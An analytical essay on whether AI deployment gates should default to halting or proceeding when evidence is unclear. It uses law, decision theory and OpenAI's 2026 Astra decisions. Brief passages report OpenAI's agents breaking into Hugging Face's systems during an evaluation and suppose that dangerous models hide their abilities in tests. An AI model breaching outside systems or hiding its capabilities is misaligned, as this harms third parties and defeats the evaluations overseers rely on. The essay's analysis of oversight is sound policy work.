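# Default halt and default proceed in the design of AI deployment gates

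## What a deployment gate is and who carries the burden at each step

A deployment gate is a decision point that an AI system must pass before it moves to wider or riskier use. It might be a meeting where executives approve a launch, a government office that grants access to a model, or a company rule about which staff may use it. Every gate has a default, which is what happens when nobody acts or the evidence is unclear. A default-halt gate stays shut until someone offers affirmative evidence of safety and the decision-maker accepts it. A default-proceed gate opens unless someone with a recognised right to object does so successfully. Clear evidence of safety or danger should lead to the same decision at either kind of gate, so the choice between them matters mostly when the evidence is poor or someone fails to act.

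OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had poor evidence of this sort in August 2026 about a forthcoming model called Astra. After several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's published rules, a model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The result was unclear because the tests had shown neither that Astra could do this nor that it couldn't.

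Two release committees that receive that result just before a planned launch can reach opposite decisions, even if they agree about every fact in the report. One uses a default-halt gate, which blocks release unless somebody has shown the model to be safe enough. Nobody has, so the committee calls off the launch. The other releases the model because its default-proceed gate allows release unless somebody has shown the model to be dangerous, and nobody has done that either.

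OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold after all, and that new safeguards had made it fit for release.

A gate can produce a false release, which lets a dangerous system through, or a false halt, which holds back a system that was safe enough. Default halt turns unclear results into halts, so it accepts more false halts in exchange for fewer false releases. Default proceed makes the opposite trade. On OpenAI's later assessment, a launch on 8 August would have put a Critical-level model into use before the company had finished the protections it thinks that level needs. The launch never happened, so this was a near miss rather than an actual false release. False halts are harder to document because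 no one sees how the halted system would have behaved in use.

### Default, evidence, persuasion and standard

The designers of an AI deployment gate can decide four things separately: what happens if nobody acts, who must provide evidence, who loses if the evidence fails to convince, and how convincing it must be. People who argue about "the burden of proof" for AI tend to treat these as one question.

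Courts were assigning burdens of proof long before AI deployment gates existed. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* reproduces a standard dictionary definition, under which the burden determines who loses when there is no evidence or the answer is too difficult to find. The burden has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to produce evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker undecided.

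The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how much can hang on the duty to persuade. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities had challenged the education plan that his school district offered, and they wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had to persuade him, and ruled for the district. A federal court then said that the duty lay with the district. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. Nothing about the boy or the plan had changed. (The Supreme Court eventually put the duty back on the parents.)

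The case also shows that the duty to persuade is separate from the default action. Under the same statute, a "stay-put" rule keeps a child in the current placement during a dispute, no matter who brought the challenge. Congress wrote that default into the law but didn't specify who bears the burden of persuasion, which is why the question had to go to the Supreme Court. An AI gate can have the same gap if its rules keep a model in limited testing during a review without settling who wins at the end.

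The remaining element is the standard of proof. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat it as a threshold T, where the court accepts a claim if it thinks the probability of the claim exceeds T. They show that T doesn't determine who must bring evidence, even when T is high. If both sides hold a videotape that would settle the matter, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it, a defendant whom the tape would clear will play it. If no tape appears, the court can therefore infer that it shows fault, whether T is 1% or 99%. The example depends heavily on the perfect tape, and AI evaluators have nothing like one. Even so, how sure the decision-maker must be is a separate choice from who must present evidence first.

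The duties can fall on different parties. In some American jurisdictions, a defendant who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The defendant needs only slight evidence; *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* mentions formulas as low as a "scintilla". An AI gate could work similarly, with an outside evaluator having to produce some credible sign of danger and the developer then having to persuade the decision-maker that the model is safe enough.

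The standard of proof also determines how much the duty to persuade matters. In *Schaffer*, the Supreme Court remarked that very few cases end in an exact tie, which is plausible when a side needs only slightly stronger evidence to win. But if a developer must show 95% confidence in safety, every result below that threshold counts as a failure to persuade, including many that lean towards safety.

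Whether a gate is called default-halt or default-proceed is therefore a poor guide to how strict it is. Suppose tests suggest that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous (the numbers here are invented). Gate A is default-halt, but its developer need only show that the model is more likely safe than not, so the gate opens. Gate B is default-proceed, but a well-funded evaluator with full access to the model can block the release by showing a 10% chance of danger, so the gate stays shut. Gate B is stricter for any model whose chance of being dangerous is between 10% and 50%. But if the evaluator lost its funding and nobody else objected, gate B would open for every model, while gate A would stay shut until the developer filed its evidence. The default determines what happens when a party is missing, while the standard of proof matters mostly when both parties take part.

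### From the training run to continued use

An AI system usually meets several gates in turn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path into research, use by company staff and use by outsiders, with a safety review before a model advances. A finer division is useful here because who has to act, and whether silence counts as approval, differ from step to step.

| Step | Who must act under default halt | Who must act under default proceed | What silence means |
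|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a training run | The research team shows that containment and evidence of good behaviour suffice | A safety or security team gives a reason to stop | Halt: the run waits. Proceed: the run goes on |
| Internal deployment | The team that wants the model takes it through a review | A colleague objects, or a regulator who has learned that the model exists | Halt: staff do without it. Proceed: staff use it, perhaps unknown to outsiders |
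| Access for selected testers | Each tester applies and someone approves | Someone objects to a particular tester | Halt: no access. Proceed: access |
| General release | The developer persuades the decision-maker that the model and its safeguards are safe enough | An objector shows danger before the launch date | Halt: no launch. Proceed: launch on schedule |
| Open-weight release | The developer shows that the model is safe enough even for users who strip out its safeguards | An objector wins before publication | Halt: the weights stay private. Proceed: the weights are public for good |
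| Continued operation | The operator justifies carrying on, at each renewal or after each alert | Whoever wants withdrawal shows harm | Halt: the system stops. Proceed: the system keeps running |

Training belongs in the table because a model can do harm before any release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, argued that this can happen through internal use or through theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). In August 2026 OpenAI applied a default halt at this step. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that its largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller runs supplied more evidence of alignment, which means that models behave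 as their developers intend. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes it as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." This makes a halt the default and puts the burden on those who want to resume, but outsiders have no way to check whether the company is "confident."

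Internal deployment is the step that the law covers least. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and they find that legal duties apply mainly once a product reaches the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise reports experts' worry that internal use is a loophole. For outsiders, the gate is therefore default-proceed, since a regulator can hardly object to a system it doesn't know about. A gate also needs a definite point at which review happens, but Kwon and Casper point out that companies can retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously, with no release date to trigger a review.

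Companies can still build their own gates. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, says that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. Anthropic, a rival developer, chose a waiting period in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. A waiting period is a default halt only if someone must approve the model's use when the period ends. If the model becomes available automatically, the default is to proceed, and the wait gives people time to object.

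*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls default halt for selected testers "Deny by Default" and reserves it for the most dangerous cyber capabilities, with identity checks and monitoring for the few defenders who get access. The US government went further with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a press report that officials would approve access customer by customer, which makes every customer a separate gate. He thought the arrangement was terrible, mainly because it was opaque and ad hoc. Andrew Curran, whom he also quotes, pointed out that strict control of release does not slow training, so the gap grows between what a company has and what the public can use.

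Most people picture general release when they think of a gate. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Falling short of that bar was enough to hold the model back, and nobody had to show that it would hurt a customer.

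Many company rules mix the two defaults. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes rules under which a company must have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and delays if they are missing. Development proceeds until somebody finds X, and then halts until somebody supplies Y. Of the twelve company policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The if-then form does not specify what follows when the tests for X are unclear. When OpenAI faced this in August, it tightened its controls as soon as it could no longer rule X out. Under the same rule, another company could have proceeded until it had proof of X.

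An open-weight release publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can run it. The files can't be recalled, so no later gate can catch an error. Default halt also meets its most principled opposition here. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm, so a regulator who demands that guarantee ends up forbidding direct access to models and leaving great power with the few people inside companies who still have access. This seems right as an argument against demanding certainty. It has less force against a default-halt gate that requires less than certainty, though the worry about concentrated power remains.

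Continued operation mostly follows default proceed, but OpenAI's August rules include an exception. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise, the company expects them to pause the activity. The alert therefore shifts the burden to anyone who wants to continue, and they must meet a high standard of proof.

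### Why the burden reverses at launch

Before a release, whoever wants to go ahead has to justify it, and afterwards whoever wants to withdraw the system has to justify that. Often nobody has chosen this switch. It follows from a rule that sounds neutral, that the party who wants to change the present state of affairs bears the risk of failing to prove its case. In *Schaffer*, the Supreme Court took this rule from a treatise on evidence and added that it would bind school districts just as it bound parents if a district were the one asking for change.

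If the burden falls on whoever wants to change the status quo, launching a model shifts that burden. Before launch, the developer carries it, because the developer wants to release the model. Once customers have built the model into their work, which can happen within days, the burden falls on anyone who wants it withdrawn.

The decision can then depend on timing when it should depend on evidence. If an evaluator reports a week before launch that she cannot rule out a danger, she may stop the release at a default-halt gate. If her tests run two weeks late, the same finding leads only to more testing while the model stays in use. A developer who wants to avoid a halt therefore has an incentive to launch before the slow tests finish.

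The burden can shift in a similar way at every earlier step. Once engineers rely on a model internally, anyone who wants to pause it has to justify doing so. A blanket pause shifts the burden back to those who want to keep using the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and OpenAI afterwards stopped a broad class of model use in its research clusters. It then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide whether each project could safely resume. Approvals that expired after a fixed period would also shift the burden back, without waiting for an accident.

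### How the question entered the AI debate

The question entered the AI debate largely through an April 2023 forum essay, *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023). Akash objected to an assumption he or she saw among people who test language models, that testers had to find evidence of danger and that a model counted as safe if they found none. Akash had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy as long as ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, could find nothing wrong. Akash argued that developers should have to show safety, instead of evaluators having to show danger.

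*Shifting the burden of proof* gives three reasons for placing that burden on developers. The possible losses (human extinction or permanent disempowerment) far exceed the gain from having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Tests may never become good enough to catch most dangers, especially in a system with an incentive to hide them. Developers also have more money, expertise and access than any independent auditor. The essay uses American drug regulation as its model because there the company does the research and waits for approval.

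The point about resources has good support in the economics of litigation. Other things being equal, Hay and Spier would give the burden to whichever side can produce the evidence more cheaply, and for a new AI model that is nearly always the developer. But in *Schaffer*, the Supreme Court accepted that schools know more than parents and still left the burden on the parents, partly because the law gave parents access to the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation at public expense. Outside evaluators with comparable rights could carry the burden more fairly than the testers Akash had in mind.

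Developers can carry the burden of proving safety without having to reach near-certainty, as manufacturers in other industries do. Akash wrote of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" but admitted that researchers had no concrete account of the evidence that would establish it. If nobody knows what would count as proof, demanding it amounts to a ban, but that objection concerns how much proof is required, not who must provide it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that manufacturers already carry the burden in mature high-risk industries. They usually meet it with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

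By September 2026 a leading developer had moved some way towards the essay's position. Lehane wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place. His proposal does not specify whom they must convince. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, had already objected to private companies alone deciding what is "safe enough", and Akash wanted a government or government-approved body to review the evidence. When OpenAI restarted its training run in August and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it both carried the burden and judged whether it had met it.

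## When halting costs less than proceeding on an unclear test result

An unclear result leaves some probability q that the model is dangerous, so the decision-maker has to risk either releasing a dangerous model (a false release) or halting a safe one (a false halt). A false release causes a net loss L, which is the harm the model does minus any good it does. A false halt deprives people of a benefit B, such as the work the model would have done during the delay. Releasing a safe model or halting a dangerous one is the right decision, so neither counts as a loss.

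The expected cost of releasing is q × L, and the expected cost of halting is (1 − q) × B. Releasing is cheaper when the first number is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

q < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the halt threshold, the probability of danger above which halting is better in expectation. It depends only on the ratio of L to B. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false release is 9 times as bad as a false halt, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. At a 1% threshold, a committee would be right to halt a model even if it believed the model was 98% likely to be safe.

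Doctors make a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order another test first. An AI committee can often test for longer, and waiting has its own value, but suppose for now that it must decide on the results it has.

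### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of the models that reach a gate are dangerous (all the numbers in this example are invented). The evaluators' test can end in a pass, an unclear result or a fail. Dangerous models get these results 10%, 50% and 40% of the time, and safe models get them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. For 10,000 models, 500 of them dangerous, the results look like this:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Probability of danger (q) | Halting costs less if L is above |
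|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50 | 4,750 | 1.0% | 95 B |
| Unclear | 250 | 4,275 | 5.5% | 17.1 B |
| Fail | 200 | 475 | 29.6% | 2.4 B |

Default halt holds back the 4,525 models with unclear results along with those that failed, which gives 50 false releases (0.5% of all cases) and 4,750 false halts (47.5%). Default proceed releases the models with unclear results along with those that passed, which gives 300 false releases (3%) and 475 false halts (4.75%).

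Moving from default proceed to default halt prevents 250 false releases and adds 4,275 false halts, or about 17 false halts for every false release prevented. Default halt therefore does less damage overall if the damage from one false release (L) is more than about 17 times the damage from one false halt (B). If L is 50 times B, total damage is 7,250 B under default halt and 15,475 B under default proceed. If L is 10 times B, default proceed does less damage, at 3,475 B compared with 5,250 B under default halt.

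The unclear result raised the probability of danger only from 5% to 5.5%, because dangerous models got unclear results only slightly more often than safe ones did. The committee's decision therefore rests almost entirely on what it believed before the test. The result would matter more if dangerous models were especially likely to produce unclear results, perhaps because they hid some of their abilities. If 80% of dangerous models produced unclear results, q would rise to 8.6%, and default halt would be better once L passed about 11 B.

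The other two rows show when the test result cannot change the decision. If L is above 95 B, halting is better even after a pass, and if L is below 2.4 B, releasing is better even after a fail.

### When a clean result is too weak

The default still matters after a model passes its tests, because the probability of danger can remain above the halt threshold. For example, a simpler test might catch 80% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. With the same 5% prior (the probability of danger before the test), 500 of every 10,000 models are dangerous. The test misses 100 of them and clears 8,550 of the 9,500 safe models, so a model that passes has a 100 in 8,650 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.2%. If L is 99 times B, the threshold is 1%, and the committee should halt. If the test caught 83% of dangerous models, the probability would fall just below 1% and the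 committee could proceed. With a threshold of 0.1%, the test would have to catch more than 98%.

A clean test result is still unclear if it doesn't rule out the danger to the degree the decision requires.

Rare harms make the problem much worse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a dangerous model would produce nothing harmful on a fixed set of test prompts. With 520 prompts, the size of one widely cited benchmark, a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of producing none during the test. If the rate is once in 10,000 prompts, the chance is 95%.

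Kaur then applies the same expected-cost rule to a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator wants to tell whether a model has a worrying rate of harm or half that rate, and initially considers the two equally likely. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful outputs. If it is 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097, while the largest benchmark Kaur reviewed had 2,100. These figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial. Real benchmarks contain many rewordings of the same request, so the true requirements are probably higher.

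More discriminating tests can do better than longer ones. Kaur describes an expert team whose attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one full campaign by that team fails, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine, which would lower the 5% prior in the example to about 0.6%. But the evaluators must know both success rates. To measure the first, they need to try the attack on a model they know to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a trial.

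### Why a fixed default is needed at all

Legal scholars have developed more fully the idea that consequences should determine how much evidence is enough. American civil courts ordinarily ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that nobody would choose a medical treatment this way. A doctor deciding on surgery also considers how much the operation would help a sick patient and hurt a healthy one.

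Most of Kaplow's article is about penalties for past acts, where the threshold mainly affects how people behave beforehand. An AI gate is closer to his separate case of rules that permit or prohibit future conduct, such as driving licences and drug approvals. For these, he multiplies three ratios. The first is the number of harmful acts that come up for decision divided by the number of harmless ones. The second is how many times more likely the evidence is if the act is harmful than if it is harmless. The third is society's gain from stopping a harmful act divided by its loss from stopping a harmless one. In the worked example, the product is (5/95) × (50/45) × (L/B). The committee should halt if this is above 1, which again means L/B must be above about 17.

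The more-likely-than-not rule ignores how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so it gives the right answer only when both are equally harmful. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should demand much more confidence before licensing someone to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence. The rule can also be too strict. A drug that helps fewer than half of patients may deserve approval if it helps those patients dramatically and its side effects are mild.

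In a footnote, Kaplow says that the default is "immaterial" to this analysis. This follows from his assumptions that the decision-maker can calculate q for every result and knows L and B. Such a decision-maker compares q with the threshold, so a default would only settle exact ties. For this ideal decision-maker, the right default is the best action on an unclear result.

Real committees don't agree on L, B or the prior. If they had to settle all three at every gate, they would often do so days before a planned launch, with people in the room who badly want a particular answer. A fixed default settles the matter in advance for a whole class of models, though it will be wrong for some of them.

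Different assumptions about the risk of AI and the value of growth can reverse the decision to proceed. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for economic growth of 10% a year. He assumes that each year of using advanced AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure he says is made up. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the best plan is to use the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If wellbeing levels off as people get richer, the acceptable risk falls to 4%, or to 2% if it levels off faster. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best plan in all three cases is never to use the AI.

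Jones's calculation is about AI as a whole, so his percentages aren't thresholds for any single release. But it shows that people who agree on every fact about the technology can still set different thresholds because they value its benefits differently. He notes that poorer people would rationally accept more risk than richer people because extra consumption is worth more to them, so a committee has to decide whose benefits it is counting.

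The prior is no easier to estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks in the survey and above 10% for five of them, even assuming that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safety measures. But these estimates are for broad categories of risk, and a committee needs to know what share of the models that reach its gate are dangerous. It can't leave the prior out either, which Kaplow compares to a doctor interpreting a test without asking how common the disease is.

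Disagreement about L tends to favour default halt. Suppose half the committee thinks L is 5 B and the other half thinks it is 500 B. If the first group is right, default halt wastes about 3,000 B across the 10,000 models in the example. If the second group is right, default proceed wastes about 121,000 B. A committee that gives both views equal weight should halt on unclear results, because the possible waste from proceeding is much larger. The weakness of this method is that the highest estimate dominates, so one member who insists that L is a million times B can outweigh everyone else.

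### When the probabilities are guesses or the loss has no limit

Sometimes the committee can't sensibly estimate q. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He mentions AI as a possible example.

A rough range for q may still be enough to decide. If everyone accepts that q is between 2% and 10%, and the threshold is 1%, the committee should halt whatever the exact value of q. If the threshold is 20%, it should proceed. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It fails when the threshold falls inside the range, as it would at 5%, or when nobody can agree on a range.

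Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that decision-makers can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Someone who crosses a road is acting as if the chance of being hit is small. Likewise, a committee that releases a model while believing that L is 99 times B is acting as if q is below 1%. This is a good argument for stating the number so that others can challenge it, but it gives the committee no grounds for believing the number. Sunstein cites the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who gives a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. It's hard to imagine anyone acting on that figure.

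Another difficulty arises if L is infinite, as it might be for someone who counts all the generations that extinction would prevent. The halt threshold is then zero, and since no test can bring q down to zero, no model could be released. The same reasoning favors release for someone who treats B as infinite because AI might end disease for all future generations. If both are infinite, the formula is undefined. Phillips-Robins still prefers weighing costs and benefits to a general rule of precaution, but warns against relying on the numbers alone when they depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

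Maximin, the main rival rule, doesn't use probabilities. Under it, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of releasing a model might be a catastrophe, while the worst outcome of halting it is usually a lost benefit, so maximin favours halting. Sunstein explains the rule's appeal with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks like the obvious choice.

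The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores probabilities even when people have some idea of them. If the chance of the bullet is one in ten million and option B nearly always ends in the slap, A may well be the better choice. At an AI gate, maximin would lead to the same decision for a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous and one with a one-in-ten-million chance. It would also halt models that pass their tests, because a pass never excludes danger completely. Gardiner's version avoids some of this by counting only credible threats. But the rule was supposed to work without probabilities, and deciding which threats are credible requires at least a rough judgement of them.

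Gardiner, following John Rawls, limits maximin to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could end in something unacceptable. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy for AI. It might hold for a slightly better version of a model that people already have, since they would lose little by waiting a few months. It is much less plausible for a system that might speed up medical research.

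Jones's results support the same conclusion. If wellbeing levels off as people get richer, even unlimited consumption raises it only modestly, so people lose little by halting. But he finds that people should tolerate much larger risks if AI would also make them live longer, because the benefit, like the risk, is then measured in lives.

Halting can also have a terrible worst case. If a hospital goes without a model that would have found the flaws in its software, an attacker may find them first. Sunstein objects to maximin when avoiding one worst case would impose high costs, remove large benefits or create new risks that are just as uncertain. In an earlier essay, *Maximin*, he argued that the rule is generally a bad guide for regulators because it is likely to reduce wellbeing. One of the exceptions he allowed is a worst case that is both very bad and not improbable, but the expected-cost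 rule would usually lead to halting in that case anyway. Maximin is therefore most useful as an argument for default halt at gates where a delay would do little harm and nobody can estimate the odds of a credible disaster.

### Who pays for a false release

So far, L has included the losses of everyone the model affects. A developer that decides for itself may count only the share s of L that it expects to bear. If it loses all of B when it halts, its own halt threshold is B / (B + sL).

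In the worked example with L = 50B, halting is better for society when q is above about 2%. For a developer that bears a tenth of the loss, halting is better only when q is above about 17%. An unclear result leaves q at 5.5%, so halting is better for society and releasing the model is better for the developer, even if they agree on every fact about the test. More testing would resolve the disagreement only if it moved q below 2% or above 17%.

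The gap between the developer's threshold and society's depends on how the developer's share of the loss compares with its share of the benefit. Customers often gain more from a new model than they pay for it, so the developer doesn't capture all of the benefit B. If it bore a tenth of the loss and received a tenth of the benefit, its threshold would be the same as society's. But its share of the loss may be much smaller than its share of the benefit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that AI firms capture large private gains while their release decisions leave out the losses from catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, and says that companies may have too little incentive to reduce harms to other people, especially when those harms are delayed or hard to trace.

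*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defending it. A firm that fears breaches may hold back some deployment to protect itself. But when outsiders bear part of the loss, it never deploys less than would be best for society and often deploys more. A regulator that can limit deployment but can't control the firm's defences has to rely more on that limit.

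Competition can raise the developer's threshold further, because customers may switch to a rival during a delay. The developer loses that business, but for society this is largely a transfer from one company to another. The developer's private B may therefore be larger than the benefit that society loses.

In an extreme case, the size of the possible disaster has no effect on the decision to halt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit both rivals equally no matter who caused it. Each rival faces the same possible loss whether it goes first or second, so the loss cancels out of the comparison and neither has a reason to wait.

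This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the race has already begun and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Tan discusses earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals choose before the race begins and can settle on restraint if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 while rivals were competing for the same customers, which also suggests that the real market is less extreme than Tan assumes.

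Tan proposes making the developer liable for the losses of both rivals, or requiring the winner to share the prize. Liability raises s, the developer's share of the loss, which brings its threshold closer to society's. No court could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers because they can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. But even after a survivable disaster, a company can't pay more than it owns. Its share of the loss therefore shrinks as the loss grows, so its threshold is furthest from society's for the most destructive models.

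## Waiting to learn more, and releases that cannot be undone

So far, we have assumed that the committee must release or halt based on the results it already has. Usually it can also hold the model back for a while and keep testing. This makes sense if the tests might change the decision and the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents.

Suppose a model will be useful for ten months before a better one replaces it (the numbers here are invented). If it is safe, it does 1 unit of good a month, for a total of 10. If it is dangerous, it does 10 units of net harm a month, for a total of 100. The model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, while never releasing it has an expected value of 0. If those were the only choices, the committee should release it, since 5% is below the halt threshold of about 9%.

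Now suppose two more months of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous. The delay reduces the benefit by a fifth, to 8, but the company would never release a dangerous model, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6.

| Situation | Release now | Wait two months |
|---|---|---|
| The test is decisive | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones | 4.5 | 6.0 |
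| The test is decisive, but the company could also spot the harm and recall the model after a month, which cuts the loss to 10 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 4.5 | 3.6 |

In the last row, the committee takes the same gamble two months later, with the possible gain and loss both a fifth smaller. The other results would hold even with somewhat longer delays. A decisive test would be worth waiting for even if it took five months, and immediate release would be the better choice as long as a recall came within about four months.

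### Option value

In economics, option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple version with two periods. Development is permanent, and people learn at the start of the second period whether it is a good idea. If they have waited, they can then choose the better option, but if they built in the first period, it is too late to change course.

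The option value is the difference between choosing after the discovery and committing to a choice before it:

option value = E[max(release, halt)] − max(E[release], E[halt])

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes. In the example, waiting is worth 7.6 if the committee can act on what it learns and 3.6 if it can't, so the option value is 4. A committee that doesn't account for learning will compare 4.5, the value of releasing now, with 3.6 and release the model. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax on the irreversible action. Subtracting 4 from the value of releasing now leaves 0.5, which is less than 3.6, so waiting is the better choice.

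Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are not averse to risk. Both results concern the simplest choices, such as all-or-nothing ones. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between the present and the future.

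An irreversible project can still be worth doing, as Arrow and Fisher said. Option value is never negative, but it may be smaller than what is lost by delaying, and it is zero if no possible finding would change the decision.

Waiting can also help because the action itself may improve in the meantime, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. OpenAI got better information and better safeguards in the weeks after its unclear result on Astra.

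### Knowing when to stop testing

"Test further" is an incomplete instruction, because a cautious committee could go on testing for ever. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a stopping rule during the Second World War, known as the sequential test. After each observation, the tester calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the results so far are if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. Let α be the chance of halting a safe model that the committee will tolerate, and β the chance of releasing a dangerous one. Wald's rule is approximately:

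- halt if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- release if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise, keep testing.

With both error rates at 5%, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. Suppose dangerous models misbehave in 10% of test sessions and safe ones in 1%. Each misbehaviour multiplies the ratio by 10, and each clean session multiplies it by about 0.91. A model that never misbehaves can be released after 31 sessions. Two misbehaviours in the first 19 sessions halt the release, while a model that misbehaves once needs 56 clean sessions before release. A fixed-length test would need 61 sessions per model to keep both error rates within 5%, and nearly three-quarters of safe models would finish Wald's test in about half that.

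To apply the rule, the tester must know how often dangerous models misbehave under test, which Kaur found that laboratories rarely measure. The rule also doesn't specify whether customers can use the model while testing continues, so that still depends on the gate's default.

### What only use can teach

The main argument against waiting is that the most useful evidence about a technology comes from using it. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made "permissionless innovation" the slogan for this view in his 2014 book of that name. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. His rule is a default-proceed gate that holds objectors to a high standard of proof.

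Rare failures give this argument some force, because detecting them can take far more prompts than the benchmarks Kaur reviewed contain, and a popular chatbot receives that many in well under an hour. The difficulty is noticing when one of those prompts leads to harm.

The economists Fisher and Hanemann accepted that a company may have to drill to find out whether a field holds oil, and that this strengthens the case for some drilling. They thought such cases were unusual in environmental policy. Biologists, by contrast, can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

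*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies the distinction to AI. In its two-period model, society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of adoption, so it rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

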